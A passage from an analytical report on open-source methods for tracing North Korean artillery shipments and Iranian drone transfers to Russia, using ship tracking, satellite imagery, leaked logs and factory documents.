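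The test also doesn't show that the *Maria* sailed directly to Vostochny. In 96 hours at 12 knots, a ship can cover about 1,150 nautical miles. The route from Najin to Vostochny by way of Busan is roughly 930, so the *Maria* had time for a short call at Busan. Shorter intervals rule out more detours. NK Pro's *Russian port receives first suspected North Korean weapons shipment in month* reports that the *Lady R* picked up containers on a Tuesday at Rason, the city that includes Najin port, and reached Vostochny that Thursday with a full deck. Most of the containers were gone by Friday. At 12 knots, the ship could have covered only about 580 nautical miles in two days, too few for a detour to Busan.

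IStories used the same reasoning to challenge the *Angara*'s official logs, which recorded at least two trips to Qingdao in China. Qingdao is about 1,000 nautical miles from Vladivostok, or three and a half days each way at 12 knots. The logged trips were too brief for a round trip at that speed, and the *Angara* was seen at Najin during one of them.

### The dark visits to Vostochny

CSIS counted at least 19 visits by dark vessels to Vostochny between mid-October 2023 and early February 2024. On at least five of these visits, the ship looked like the *Maria*. Another ship resembled the *Maia-1*, which CSIS had seen at Najin on 1 February and found at Vostochny four days later.

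CSIS argued that turning off AIS at a busy commercial port is a sign of deliberate concealment. The other ships there strengthen this argument, because a failed receiver or jamming would have made them vanish from the tracking data too. Few ships broadcast at Najin, so there is much less to compare with.

The 19 visits may not all have been deliveries of shells. The ships both unloaded and loaded containers, and CSIS published matching images from Najin for only two of the voyages. Many of the 19 are probably the Russian end of voyages that CSIS had already counted among its 25 visits to Najin, so adding the two figures would probably count those trips twice.

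### How often a gap is innocent

Ford and colleagues give three main causes of AIS gaps: too many ships transmitting in one area, poor equipment on the ship or at the receiver, and crews deliberately switching AIS off. Small vessels may also not be legally required to carry AIS.

Gaps in AIS tracking are common even near well-equipped ports. *High-Resolution Mapping of Port Dynamics from Open-Access AIS Data in Tokyo Bay* (2026) describes a ship whose signal disappeared inside the bay before the ship reached its first berth and returned 23 hours later, as the ship headed for its second. The likely cause was patchy receiver coverage. An analyst without a map of that coverage could easily have mistaken the gap for a secret port call.

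The best measurements of how often ships deliberately switch off AIS come from fishing. In *Unseen overlap between fishing vessels and top predators in the northeast Pacific*, deliberate switching off accounted for only 11 to 16 per cent of the fishing activity that AIS missed. Most of the rest came from technical problems such as low satellite coverage. Welch, Clavelle and colleagues (2022) estimated in *Hot spots of unseen fishing vessels* that deliberate disabling hid up to 6 per cent of fishing vessels' activity worldwide. These shares may not apply to cargo ships, which are larger and usually have better equipment, but no comparable figure exists for the arms routes.

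Matching ships to satellite images avoids mistaking a gap in AIS data for a voyage, but it also finds many innocent ships. *Maritime Activities Observed Through Open-Access Positioning Data* (2025) uses a worldwide comparison of satellite images and AIS by Paolo and colleagues, and reports that 21 per cent of vessels in the Baltic did not appear in AIS between 2017 and 2021. Fishing vessels were especially likely to be missing.

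Jamming is another explanation that does not implicate the crew. It usually affects every ship in an area, so analysts look for many ships that lose their signals or jump to false positions at the same time. *AIS-Based Maritime GNSS RFI Monitoring With Multi-Vessel Coherence and Communication-Integrity Artifact Mitigation* (2026) proposes a way to automate this, but states that AIS data alone cannot show whether a single ship's silence comes from jamming, a fault or the crew. The method also works less well where traffic is sparse.

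A pattern across several voyages is much better evidence of deliberate concealment than any one gap. The *Angara*'s transmitter worked all the way to Tianjin and back, so a fault would not explain why it then sent no signal on repeated trips to North Korea.

### The Caspian route

Ships carry cargo between Iran and Russia across the Caspian Sea, mainly from Amirabad and Anzali on the Iranian coast to Astrakhan and Olya near the mouth of the Volga. Smaller ships can continue up the Volga and through a canal to the Don, which leads to the Sea of Azov. AIS gaps are very common on this route.

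| Month | Gaps in the Caspian | Ships counted |
|---|---|---|
| September 2021 | 343 | All |
| August 2022 | 278 | All |
| September 2022 | 440 | All |
| May 2023 | 856 | Russian and Iranian flags |
| June 2023 | 843 | Russian and Iranian flags |
| July 2023 | 822 | Russian and Iranian flags |

The figures for 2021 and 2022 come from Lloyd's List Intelligence's *Vessel AIS gaps linked to suspected Russia-Iran arms trade* (2026), which describes the autumn of 2022 despite its later date. These figures include only gaps of at least 30 hours. The 2023 figures come from *Dark Deals on the Caspian* (Nelson, 2023), which doesn't give a minimum length. The apparent doubling may therefore partly reflect a different definition.

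Even in the shorter series, the published figures conflict. Lloyd's List, the company's sister publication, put the September 2022 total 37 per cent above August's, which implies about 321 gaps in August, not 278. It also called September's total the highest since May 2021. So the Caspian had a similar number of gaps in May 2021, before Russia invaded Ukraine and more than a year before the first Iranian drones appeared in Ukraine.

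Lloyd's List also made a narrower count of voyages on which a ship seemed to be hiding a call at a Russian or Iranian port. It found 48 in August 2022 and 60 in September, when there was about one such voyage for every seven gaps. Even these hidden calls may have involved oil or other sanctioned goods rather than arms. On the Volga and Don, only 172 of the 522 gaps recorded that September related to trade with Caspian ports.

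Nelson goes further and treats the surge in gaps as a sign of a substantial increase in illegal arms trading. Her figures don't support that on their own. In May 2023, 138 Russian-flagged ships had 657 gaps, almost five each, and 48 Iranian ships had about four each. Gaps are too common to be used to identify the few ships carrying weapons. Her main example, the *Lauga*, sailed from Astrakhan and stopped near the edge of Iranian waters before its tracking signal apparently disappeared. She infers that it made a delivery to Iran, but the IMO number she gives has six digits instead of seven, which makes the ship harder to check.

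Knowing which ships have carried weapons before gives better leads. United24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet, links the *Port Olya 4*, destroyed in August 2025, to earlier military cargoes between Iran and Russia. In April 2026, according to UNN's *Russia and Iran intensified maritime traffic in the Caspian Sea*, analysts used tracking services to identify a cluster of Russian cargo ships at Amirabad, including the *Pola Yaroslava* and *Baku Breeze*. Some ships in the area had carried military cargo before. However, United24 suggests that ships crowded into Amirabad simply because an Israeli strike on Anzali in March had left few other ports available.

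Even a well-founded suspicion about a ship in the Caspian is hard to follow up. Only five countries border the sea, and in 2018 they signed a convention that bars other countries' warships. JCFA, a Jerusalem think tank, notes that a ship can sail from Russia to Iran without passing through a strait that an American ally controls. The other three coastal states could question a passing ship, but Nelson reports concern that they avoid confronting Russian-flagged vessels. The officials who inspect the cargo and keep the port registers in Russia and Iran work for governments taking part in the trade. The Caspian has no equivalent of the Busan check, which depended on South Korea having no reason to help the ships.

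By 2026, ships also had far more traffic to hide in. The Maritime Executive's *The Caspian Sea is Busy Between Russia and Iran* reports that an American blockade of Iran's southern ports had pushed trade north. The governor of Gilan, an Iranian province on the Caspian, said volumes rose by 50 per cent between March and August. The shallow Volga delta also limits ship size, so carrying one ocean-going ship's load takes about 20 ships.

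Many of these ships appear on public tracking sites because they need AIS to cross the busy east-west shipping lanes safely. A ship that carries drone parts but broadcasts throughout its voyage leaves no gap in its AIS track, which would be the one visible sign of concealment. In *Is Putin's 'Caspian Express' A New Lifeline Between Russia And Iran?*, Raufoglu (2026) quotes the analyst Glen Howard, who considers the route vital to both countries but admits, "We just don't know what's in the cargoes of those ships."

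### Armed escorts and new ships in 2026

The fleet on the North Korean route seemed to be shrinking at the start of 2026. IStories found that only the *Angara* and *Lady R* were still carrying shells.

Then, in May, six Russian cargo ships appeared under naval escort. *The activity of Russian Navy vessels in the waters surrounding Japan* (Japan's Ministry of Defense, 2026) reports that Japan's navy spotted them on 9 May about 140 km north-east of Tsushima Island, sailing south-west with two frigates, a supply ship and a tug. According to a second ministry notice, the same ten vessels passed between two of Japan's southernmost islands and entered the Pacific on 12 and 13 May. A spokesman for Japan's Joint Staff told Stars and Stripes (2026) that such a large group was "rare to see" and that he didn't know its purpose, but he thought the Russian navy might have chartered the cargo ships.

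Japan did not name the six ships, but *Ships linked with Arctic Russia spotted in North Korea* (Staalesen, 2026) reports that NK Pro did. Three of them, the *Angara*, *Lady R* and *Maia-1*, were already suspected of carrying North Korean munitions. The others were the *Lady Mariia*, *Lady D* and *Kapitan Danilkin*, and sailing in the convoy is weak evidence that they carried North Korean weapons. Staalesen names the *Lev Yashin* as another addition, and the evidence for that ship is somewhat stronger because NK Pro reported that it called at Rason several times.

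The convoy's destination is less clear. Staalesen writes that Japan reported the ships as heading to North Korea, but the Japanese notices give no destination and show the ships sailing away from North Korea. Charter 97's *Russia Has Sent A Mysterious Convoy Toward Europe* (2026) relays a guess that they were bound for Russia's European ports. Staalesen's later article, *Ship linked with North Korean weapons deliveries sailing along Norwegian coast* (2026), puts the *Maia-1* back at Rason in late May. By the feasibility test, the *Maia-1* could have turned back in time, since Rason is about 1,200 nautical miles from Japan's southern islands, or four days at 12 knots. It could not have gone to Europe first, because that voyage takes more than a month each way. The late-May date needs some caution, though, because the source Staalesen links to is NK Pro's article about the escort.

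The escort made it much riskier for anyone to stop or board the ships, but it did not hide them, and Japan's navy photographed them all. Russia used escorts elsewhere too, including for the *Sparta*'s convoy to Syria. In late October, The Maritime Executive's *Large Russian Military Cargo Convoy Forming Up in the Baltic* (2026) described an unusually large group of sanctioned cargo ships at the port of Baltiysk. The Maritime Executive's *Second Military Cargo Convoy Casts Off From Kaliningrad* (2026) reported that the group left in two parts and that three military cargo ships passed through the English Channel on 11 November, watched by the French navy.

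*Likely Russian ship docks in North Korea’s Rason port for first time* (Sokolin, 2026) reports that a likely Russian freighter docked at Rason on 20 September, the first such visit since May in the satellite images it examined. Summer fog could have hidden some visits during the gap, but probably not all. If ships had called once a month and fog had hidden half the calls, the chance of missing four in a row would be about 6 per cent. Shipments by rail could have continued throughout.

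The *Maia-1*, meanwhile, was sailing west along Russia's Arctic coast and broadcasting its position. In a free satellite image from 17 October, Staalesen found a ship resembling it near Kildin Island, north of Murmansk. AIS then showed the *Maia-1* leaving Kildin on 21 October and sailing down the Norwegian coast the next day. The image is consistent with the AIS track, but neither indicates what the ship was carrying.

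A ship may also broadcast its position as part of a deception. *Uptick in North Korean ships at Russian port suggests coal smuggling scheme* (Sokolin, 2026) reports that at least 13 North Korean vessels transmitted their positions from near a coal terminal in the Russian Far East over about a month. NK Pro suspects a scheme to disguise coal exports or other shipments. Berger described such a scheme in 2018, in which North Korean ships unloaded coal at a Russian port and other ships collected it to be sold as Russian. In that trade, an accurate AIS track to a Russian port helps make the false origin believable.

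## Estimating how many shells were shipped

Images and ship tracks can show that a ship called at Najin, but analysts have to estimate how many shells it carried. The Open Source Centre made the best-known public estimate in April 2025, for Reuters' *Thousands of troops, millions of shells*. The Centre tracked 64 voyages between September 2023 and March 2025 and concluded that they delivered 4.2 to 5.8 million artillery shells and rockets.

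The estimate multiplies three numbers:

rounds delivered = voyages × containers per voyage × rounds per container

Militarnyi's *DPRK transferred 4-6 million shells to Russia over 20 months* gives the total number of containers as 15,809, which is 247 per voyage. Dividing the centre's range by that total gives 266 to 367 rounds per container:

64 × 247 × 266 = 4.2 million

64 × 247 × 367 = 5.8 million

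The evidence is strongest for the number of voyages, which satellite images support. The number of containers per voyage is partly counted and partly modeled, and the number of rounds per container is almost entirely assumed.

### Counting the containers

For 41 of the voyages, the centre had images of the ship unloading at Dunai or Vostochny. For the other 23 it had images only from Najin, so it compared the containers loaded onto the ship with those left on the pier.

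Images from above don't show what is in a ship's hold, so the centre built 3D models of the four ships from official drawings and worked out that each could carry 200 to 500 containers of munitions. The ships may have carried less, because a half-empty hold looks the same from above as a full one. The drawings also have to be for the right ship, and the MSMT and The Maritime Executive's *North Korean Shipments of Shells to Russia Tail Off* (2026) give different IMO numbers for the *Maria*.

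The ships' weight limits provide a rough check on the centre's average of 247 containers. According to Militarnyi, the *Angara* has room for 632 containers but can carry only 7,331 tonnes, and the *Lady R* has room for 783 but can carry only 7,630 tonnes. A 20-foot container holding 23.5 tonnes of ammunition weighs nearly 26 tonnes, so the *Angara* can carry about 285 of them and the *Lady R* about 297. The average is well below both limits.

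### Filling a container on paper

To convert containers into rounds, the centre calculated that one container would hold 315 to 330 crates of 122mm shells, 224 crates of 152mm shells or 160 crates of 122mm rockets. For the mix of ammunition, it used Ukrainian sources, which suggested 60 per cent 122mm shells, 25 per cent 152mm shells and 15 per cent rockets. 122mm shells are packed one or two to a crate, and the centre assumed roughly equal numbers of each kind of crate.

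These figures are enough to rebuild the published range. If every 122mm crate holds one shell, an average container holds:

0.60 × 315 + 0.25 × 224 + 0.15 × 160 = 269 rounds

If half of the 122mm crates hold two shells, it holds:

0.60 × 315 × 1.5 + 0.25 × 224 + 0.15 × 160 = 364 rounds

Multiplying these by 15,809 containers gives 4.3 and 5.7 million, almost exactly the centre's range. So the range probably reflects uncertainty about one detail, the number of shells in a 122mm crate. If the centre really believes the split was equal, 5.8 million is closer to its best guess than to an upper limit. These figures match the centre's range only if the percentages are shares of containers. IStories describes them as shares of crates, which would give 4.0 to 5.2 million.

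The table shows how changing one assumption affects the total. Except in the first two rows, half of the 122mm crates hold two shells.

| Assumption | Total rounds |
|---|---|
| Every 122mm crate holds one shell | 4.3 million |
| Every 122mm crate holds two shells | 7.2 million |
| Half hold two | 5.7 million |
| The mix is 40% 122mm shells, 45% 152mm shells and 15% rockets | 5.0 million |
| Weight limits a container to 264 two-shell crates | 5.3 million |
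| There were 10% fewer containers | 5.2 million |
| There were 40% more voyages | 8.0 million |

The estimate depends most on how the 122mm shells were packed. Assuming two shells per crate instead of one raises the total by 70 per cent, and satellite images can't show which is right. Missed voyages are the next largest source of error. Errors in counting containers matter much less, although the counting takes most of the work.

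The weight limit in the table comes from *Counting the Rounds*, a separate estimate made in autumn 2023 by the Ukrainian analysis group Frontelligence. It found that a container of shells reaches its weight limit before it is full. A crate weighs 81 to 85 kg with one 152mm shell and 80 to 89 kg with two 122mm shells. At 23.5 tonnes per container, that allows 276 crates of 152mm shells or 264 of 122mm. The Open Source Centre's 315 two-shell crates would weigh up to 28 tonnes, slightly more than the 27 tonnes that Frontelligence gives as a container's maximum.

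Frontelligence's scenarios imply roughly 250 to 400 rounds per container, close to the centre's range. This agreement provides less support than it appears to, because two differences in their assumptions largely cancel out. Frontelligence assumed that at least half the cargo was 152mm shells, which lowers the figure, and that every 122mm crate held two rounds, which raises it.

### The leaked logs

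In March 2026 IStories published a much better record of the voyages. It had obtained movement logs and crew lists for all four ships and analysed them with the Open Source Centre.

The logs recorded more than 100 trips to Busan since 2023, a false destination that Russia's border service also entered in its own database when crews left the country. But the logs still showed when each ship left Russia and when it came back, so IStories could combine those dates with the satellite images, the South Korean port registers and the sailors' online posts.

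IStories found 145 names in the crew records, confirmed the identities of more than 100 people and located their social media accounts. One crew member of the *Angara* said that sailors had to hand in their phones at the border, but they still published more than 60 photos and videos of the voyages. In February 2024 a sailor on the *Maia-1* tagged a video as Busan, but a navigation screen in the shot showed coordinates near Najin.

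Another video took more work to place. A sailor on the *Maria* posted a sunrise on 13 December 2024, with an island briefly in view. IStories checked it in steps:

1. The logs showed that the *Maria* had left Vladivostok for "Busan" the day before.
2. The island's outline matched a 3D terrain model of Taechodo, an island about seven kilometres from Najin.
3. The sun's height and its position relative to the island matched the calculated values for that place and time.
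4. By 14 December the ship was on its way back to Russia with containers on deck.

Busan is about 500 nautical miles from Vladivostok, or nearly two days each way at 12 knots, so the dates alone make a call there very unlikely. The MSMT also published a picture, dated 14 December, of the *Maria* at Najin, and the Open Source Centre lists a voyage by the ship on that date.

The records also give some evidence of what the ships carried. In August 2023, before the container trade began, the *Angara* had 50.69 tonnes of explosive missiles on board. According to IStories, the Dossier Center, a Russian investigative group, first reported the cargo, citing the ship's documents, and UN investigators later identified missiles of exactly the same weight on board. A courier from Spetssvyaz, the state enterprise that moves secret and dangerous cargo, boarded at Sakhalin to escort the missiles. It is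 not known where the *Angara* loaded them. The captain of its first North Korean voyages had made at least eight trips to Syria on ships that supplied Russian forces. This evidence makes military cargo more likely, but it doesn't help to count shells, because the papers for the container voyages concealed what was inside.

IStories and the centre concluded that the four ships made at least 112 voyages up to January 2026, carrying 29,488 containers and 8 to 11 million rounds. The same multiplication gives:

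112 × 263 × (271 to 373) = 8 to 11 million

The centre used the same packing assumptions as the 2025 estimate, so the number of rounds per container has hardly changed. The new total is higher because it covers ten more months, includes voyages that the satellites had missed and is based on slightly more containers per voyage. It therefore does not confirm the earlier figure for rounds per container.

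The centre also had no container counts for the 32 voyages it added from the logs, so it gave each one the average load of the voyages it had already checked. These estimates account for about 8,400 of the 29,488 containers. The effect on the total is probably small. If each of the 32 voyages had carried only 200 containers, the low end of the modelled range, the total would fall by about 7 per cent.

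The 16 later voyages, which remain after subtracting the original 64 and the 32 additions, are harder to explain. They must have averaged about 330 containers each to produce the published total, unless the centre also revised its earlier counts. At 23.5 tonnes per container, that is more than the *Angara* or *Lady R* could carry. The containers may have been lighter, but then they probably held fewer shells.

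### How many voyages the satellites missed

The logs make it possible to measure the detection rate, the share of real voyages that the satellite analysts saw. Of the 112 voyages, 32 were new, so the centre had already found 80:

80 ÷ 112 = 71 per cent

Government figures allow a second test. The MSMT report counts 49 shipments between 1 January and mid-December 2024. The list that Reuters published has 35 voyages from 2 January to 14 December of that year:

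35 ÷ 49 = 71 per cent

Both rates are calculated from the published counts, and neither organisation gives a detection rate. The exact match is partly luck, because if every voyage had the same independent chance of detection, the first comparison would be compatible with a true rate of about 63 to 80 per cent, and the second with about 59 to 84 per cent. The MSMT did not publish the dates of its 49 shipments, so outsiders cannot check them one by one against the centre's list. Still, a leaked set of Russian records and a government count both imply that the satellites missed 29 per cent of voyages, far more than the 4 to 12 per cent expected from image gaps alone for a three-day stay.

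One of the voyages missing from the centre's list is the *Maia-1*'s last delivery of North Korean munitions, which IStories reports took place in March 2024. The ship last appears on the list on 12 February.

The share of voyages the centre missed seems to vary with the season but not with the ship. The *Angara* made 21 of the 64 voyages the centre saw and the *Maria* 20, and IStories also found that each made about a third of the total. The centre saw 11 voyages in January and February 2024, then only 13 from March to August. If all 14 voyages missing from the 2024 list fell in those six months, the centre saw 13 of 27, or just under half. From October to December it saw about three a month, which matches IStories' average for that period.

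These seasonal misses made the trade appear to decline earlier than it did. Reuters reported that deliveries peaked at seven in January 2024 and then dropped to around three a month. The Maritime Executive's *North Korean Missile Shipments to Russia Continue, but May Have Peaked* (2025) suggested that lower volumes might mean North Korea's stockpiles had run down. But according to the logs, the ships averaged five voyages a month until autumn 2024. Much of the apparent drop that spring was probably due to satellites detecting fewer of the voyages. The same problem affects RUSI's *Brothers in Arms*, which matched surges in deliveries to Russian offensives. Some of those surges may have appeared only because clear weather let satellites detect more of the deliveries.

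The analysts also achieved the 71 per cent detection rate under unusually favourable conditions, because they knew the ports and were looking for four known ships. The logs cover only those ships, so the rate does not count deliveries by train, by plane or on another vessel as misses. The MSMT notes that the UN Panel had raised the possibility of at least one more ship. Outsiders must therefore have seen a lower share of all arms transfers.

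Repeated voyages also made the route easier to detect. At this rate, a single voyage has a 29 per cent chance of going unseen, but the chance that five voyages all go unseen is about 0.2 per cent, if the misses are independent. Analysts were almost certain to discover a route with more than 100 voyages, even though they missed many of the individual ships.

### The rival totals

Governments have published totals both higher and lower than the centre's. South Korea's are the highest and have risen steadily. In early 2024 its defence minister gave a figure of 6,700 containers. The Moscow Times' *North Korea Shipped 13K Containers Suspected of Carrying Arms to Russia* (2024) reported 13,000 by that August. The figure had reached 28,000 by July 2025, according to The Korea Times' *North Korea supplies Russia with 12 mil rounds of 152 mm shells* (2025), and 33,000 by February 2026, according to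 *Strategic Opportunism*, a report from the Polish Institute of International Affairs.

Ukraine's military intelligence agency, the GUR, gives lower figures. It told Reuters in spring 2025 that North Korea had supplied 4 million artillery shells since mid-2023. In a statement that summer, reposted by the OSINT Ukraine Archive (2025), it gave a figure of 6.5 million rounds since June 2023.

| Estimate | Period | Containers | Rounds | Rounds per container |
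|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Source Centre | Sept 2023 to Mar 2025 | 15,809 | 4.2 to 5.8 million | 266 to 367 |
| IStories and Open Source Centre | Sept 2023 to Jan 2026 | 29,488 | 8 to 11 million | 271 to 373 |
| South Korea | To Aug 2024 | 13,000 | Over 6 million | About 460 |
| South Korea | To July 2025 | 28,000 | Over 12 million | About 430 |
| South Korea | Aug 2023 to Feb 2026 | 33,000 | Up to 15 million | About 455 |
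| Ukraine (GUR) | Mid-2023 to spring 2025 | Not given | 4 million | – |
| Ukraine (GUR) | June 2023 to summer 2025 | Not given | 6.5 million | – |
| MSMT participating state | Jan to mid-Dec 2024 | Not given | Up to 9 million | About 700, at 263 containers per voyage |

The latest South Korean and independent counts of containers differ by only about 12 per cent. Most of the difference between their estimates of rounds comes from what each assumes the containers held. South Korea calculates how many shells would fit if the containers held only 152mm shells. In August 2026 its defence ministry again gave a total of over 15 million, and RBC-Ukraine's *Північна Корея готує нову відправку військ у РФ і передає снаряди* specifies that these are 152mm equivalents. News reports of "15 million shells delivered" mistake this estimate of capacity for a count of shells.

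The figure is hard to reproduce even as a capacity. At 85 kg per crate, 450 crated 152mm shells weigh about 38 tonnes, far too much for one container. Bare shells weigh about 44 kg each, so 450 would weigh about 20 tonnes and could fit. But Frontelligence saw ammunition crates at Tikhoretsk, which suggests the shells travelled in crates.

Estimates for the same containers can differ by a factor of six depending on the assumed cargo. According to The New Voice of Ukraine, South Korea's defence minister said that the 6,700 containers could have held more than 3 million 152mm shells or 500,000 122mm rounds. The second figure is only about 75 rounds per container, so he presumably meant rockets, which are much longer than shells.

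The two Ukrainian figures also seem to cover different types of ammunition. The total rose by 2.5 million in a few months, but the GUR put deliveries for July 2025 at only about 135,000 rounds. The earlier figure of 4 million excluded mortar rounds, and the later one may include them.

### Why the MSMT's loads are so large

The MSMT's figure of 9 million rounds in 49 shipments averages about 184,000 per voyage, at least twice the 66,000 to 91,000 implied by the Open Source Centre's range. More containers per ship can't explain the gap. The top American general in Europe told Congress in April 2025 that North Korea had sent more than 13,000 containers in the past year. Over 49 voyages, that is about 265 containers each, close to the centre's figure for containers per voyage, although the periods don't match exactly.

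The difference must therefore come from the number of rounds per container, which would have to be about 700. The centre's crate counts allow at most 660, and that would require every container to hold only two-shell crates of 122mm ammunition. If the mix was as the centre assumed and every 122mm crate held two shells, 49 voyages would have carried about 5.9 million rounds.

The GUR's figures for July 2025 provide another test. It reported 7,400 tonnes of military goods, which it equated to 135,000 rounds of 122mm and 152mm ammunition, or about 55 kg per round. This fits Frontelligence's crate weights if about a quarter of the rounds were 152mm. At that weight, 184,000 rounds would total about 10,100 tonnes, well above the limits of the *Angara* and *Lady R*. The centre's loads would total 3,600 to 5,000 tonnes.

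So the 9 million rounds can't be mainly large shells, unless the other two ships carried far more than these two could. The total may include smaller ammunition, since the MSMT report lists 82mm munitions among the deliveries, and mortar bombs of that size weigh only a few kilograms. If they weigh 5 kg each when packed, they would have to make up more than a third of all rounds to bring the load within the *Angara*'s limit. But the report describes the 9 million as artillery and rocket-launcher ammunition, which does not suggest a large share of mortar bombs.

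The 9 million figure may also be a capacity estimate like South Korea's. The MSMT report says that more than 20,000 containers had arrived since September 2023. At 450 shells each, 20,000 containers would hold exactly 9 million. The match could be a coincidence, or someone may have applied a total for the whole period to 2024 alone. The report's wording, "as many as 9 million", would suit an upper limit of either kind.

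Russia's rate of fire also makes the figure look too high. RUSI averaged public estimates and got about 22,700 rounds a day since North Korean deliveries began, which would be 8.3 million in 2024. If the MSMT's figure were right, North Korea alone would have sent more shells than Russia fired. Russia also made an estimated 2 to 2.3 million shells that year, so its stockpile would have grown by nearly 3 million, minus any shells Ukraine destroyed in Russian depots.

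Applying the centre's loads to the MSMT's 49 shipments gives 3.2 to 4.4 million rounds in 2024, or 39 to 53 per cent of what Russia fired. That agrees with Ukrainian officials, who said in early 2025 that North Korea was supplying half of Russia's needs. *North Korea Now Provides Up to 40% of Russia's Artillery Ammunition* (Zakharchenko, 2026) reports a more recent Ukrainian intelligence estimate of up to 40 per cent. This agreement only modestly supports the calculation, because the centre's assumed mix also came from Ukrainian sources.

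The most credible figure for 2024 is therefore the MSMT's number of shipments multiplied by the centre's load per ship, because the logs support the 49 shipments but there is no public evidence that each carried 184,000 rounds.

### What would settle it

The most important assumptions stand in for missing records of what the containers held. A loading list for even a few voyages, with the number of crates of each type, would replace them, as would receipts from a Russian depot. Reuters reviewed nine reports from Russian artillery units, and some gave the North Korean share of the shells fired. More such reports could improve the estimate of the mix of types, though units fire what they need, which may differ from what arrived.

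Knowing the cargo's weight would help in estimating the number of shells, even without a list of contents. Suppose a train picks up 250 containers holding 5,000 tonnes of ammunition. At 55 kg per round, that is about 91,000 rounds. For the same weight to contain the MSMT's figure of 184,000 rounds, the average round would have to weigh 27 kg with its packaging, which is too light for a cargo of 122mm and 152mm shells.

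Russian railway data have begun to provide such weights. *Explosive growth* (Zayakin, 2026) found that trains carried 59,000 tonnes of "explosive materials" from the Far East between August 2025 and February 2026, mostly from Nakhodka, the city next to Vostochny. Satellite images suggest that ships made at least ten voyages from October to January. If they also called three times a month in August and September, they may have made about 16 over the whole period. Dividing the tonnage by these two counts would give 3,700 to 5,900 tonnes per voyage, or about 67,000 to 108,000 rounds at 55 kg each. This range overlaps with the Open Source Centre's and is well below the MSMT's.

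However, the railway category covers gunpowder and raw explosives as well as finished shells, and Zayakin identifies North Korea only as the most likely source. Some of the cargo may have been missiles, and some may have reached the port months before a train collected it. A firmer test would be to match one ship's arrival with the trains that left in the following days, using the weight and destination of each wagon.

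## Leaked documents from the Alabuga drone factory

The leaked ship logs mostly improved a count that satellite analysts had already begun. Leaked factory documents can show what two governments agreed, how many weapons they planned to build and what technology one gave the other. Images offer almost no evidence about these things. The fullest example comes from Alabuga, the industrial zone in Tatarstan where Russia builds the Geran-2, its version of the Iranian-designed Shahed-136, a drone that flies to a preset target and explodes.

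### What outsiders knew before the leak

In February 2023 The Wall Street Journal reported that Iranian officials had visited an empty site near the town of Yelabuga, where Russia planned to build 6,000 drones. The Institute for Science and International Security then searched company records, job advertisements, Russian news and satellite images for the manufacturer. *Is Iran Contributing to Russian Drone Manufacturing in Yelabuga?* (Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso, 2023) identified Albatross, a firm setting up in the Alabuga zone to make surveillance drones. The institute found nothing linking Albatross to Iran and could not determine who would make the Shahed drones or exactly where.

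Images alone could not have settled the question, because the factory's two main halls looked like any other industrial buildings and predated the deal. *A Closer Look at the Yelabuga UAV Factory* (Bermudez, Cha and Jun, 2026) traces them to a construction project of March 2021, nearly a year before the invasion. In January 2023, a Russian press article, cited in a footnote by Albright and colleagues, described Alabuga's plans to make drones and motor boats from composites. Leaked files later showed that staff called their attack drones "boats", so the motor boats may have been a cover story.

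### What the files contained

Two independent Russian outlets, Protokol and Razvorot, first reported on the leaked documents in July 2023. According to The Moscow Times' *Russia Assembles Iranian Drones for Use Against Ukraine* (2023), their documents described a three-stage franchise that began with Iranian drone parts labelled "Belarusian boats". *Inside the Russian Effort to Build 6,000 Attack Drones With Iran's Help* (Bennett and Ilyushina, 2023) gave a fuller account in August. Someone who worked on the project had given The Washington Post floor plans, technical drawings, staff records, memos to the Iranians and presentations for Russia's defence ministry, dating from winter 2022 to spring 2023.

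The files set out a plan to deliver 6,000 drones by September 2025. Long War Journal's *Drone Fragment Offers Clue About Russia's Shahed-136 Production Rate* (2023) gives the number of drones for each stage.

| Stage | Drones | Iran supplies | Alabuga does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, from January 2023 | 600 | Complete drones, taken apart | Reassembly |
| 2, from May 2023 | 1,332 | Engines, electronics and warheads | Airframes and assembly |
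| 3, to September 2025 | 4,068 | Little | Nearly everything, including the engine |

Iran also agreed to teach the Russians how to make the drone. By the end of spring 2023, an estimated 200 employees and 100 students had trained at Iranian plants. Alabuga's engineers drew up more than 120 questions for Iran and marked a request for a sample engine as the most important. They preferred two engines so that they could take one apart.

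The plan was vulnerable because it depended on foreign electronics. Of the 130 electronic components on the drone's parts list, only four were made in Russia, and Western companies made over 90 per cent of the chips and electrical parts. But the list is based on Iranian data, so it describes the Iranian design, and only wreckage can show what Russia later installed. The staffing plan called for 810 workers on each of three daily shifts, and the documents record trouble filling the specialist posts.

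Staff used code words, calling warheads "bumpers" and Iran "Ireland" or "Belarus". Anyone searching shipping papers or emails for the word "drone" would have missed these documents. Investigators learned the code words from the leak and could use them to read other documents. They knew, for example, that the 6,000 "motor boats" listed in a payment schedule from the same project were drones.

### Testing whether the files are genuine

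The Institute analysed the documents at The Washington Post's request and told the newspaper that they "appear authentic". Its analysis is in Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso (2023), *Highlights of Institute Assessment of Alabuga Drone Documents*.

Analysts can start with a document's metadata, which is information stored with the file, such as its creation date and the author's account name. A memo dated February 2023 is suspect if the program that made it came out in 2024. But anyone can edit metadata, and it is usually lost when somebody posts a document as an image. Emails can be checked more reliably. Many mail servers add a cryptographic signature, known as DKIM, to each message, and the signature check fails if anyone later alters the signed text. This check works only if the sender's server signed the message and the matching public key is still available.

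The contents should also agree with one another. The main hall's layout allowed for ten drones per shift. At one shift a day, 260 working days would yield 2,600 drones a year, slightly more than the 2,400 a year in an agreement that surfaced in a separate leak. Arithmetic also catches copying errors. The Moscow Times puts the cost of the contract at 115 to 130 million roubles, or up to $1.5 million. That would be only $250 per drone, so the figure must be in billions of roubles.

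The separate leak came from the Iranian side. In February 2024 a hacking group called Prana Network released 10 gigabytes of files from Sahara Thunder, an Iranian company that acted as the middleman. *Airborne Axis* (2025), a report by the Washington research group C4ADS, describes a November 2022 agreement in those files to set up production of 2,400 drones a year and make 6,000 within two and a half years. The match between the two sides' files is weaker evidence than it would normally be, because the hackers released theirs six months after the newspaper story and a forger could have copied the figure of 6,000. The differences are more reassuring. Under the November agreement Iran was to supply 6,000 kits, while the later plan needed Iranian parts for fewer than 2,000 drones. Negotiators could easily have changed the terms in between, but a forger working from the newspaper would have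 had little reason to invent the discrepancy.

Names in a leak are useful when an outside record confirms a detail that the leak only implies. The Sahara Thunder emails give the surname of the company's representative in dealings with a Russian airship maker in 2022. C4ADS found a man with that surname listed as an attaché at Iran's embassy in Moscow in the same period, and a Russian trade publication reported that he presented an Iranian helicopter at a 2017 air show. C4ADS also used aircraft tracking data to corroborate visits by Russian delegations to Iran. It still declined to confirm the files' accuracy and could not identify the hackers.

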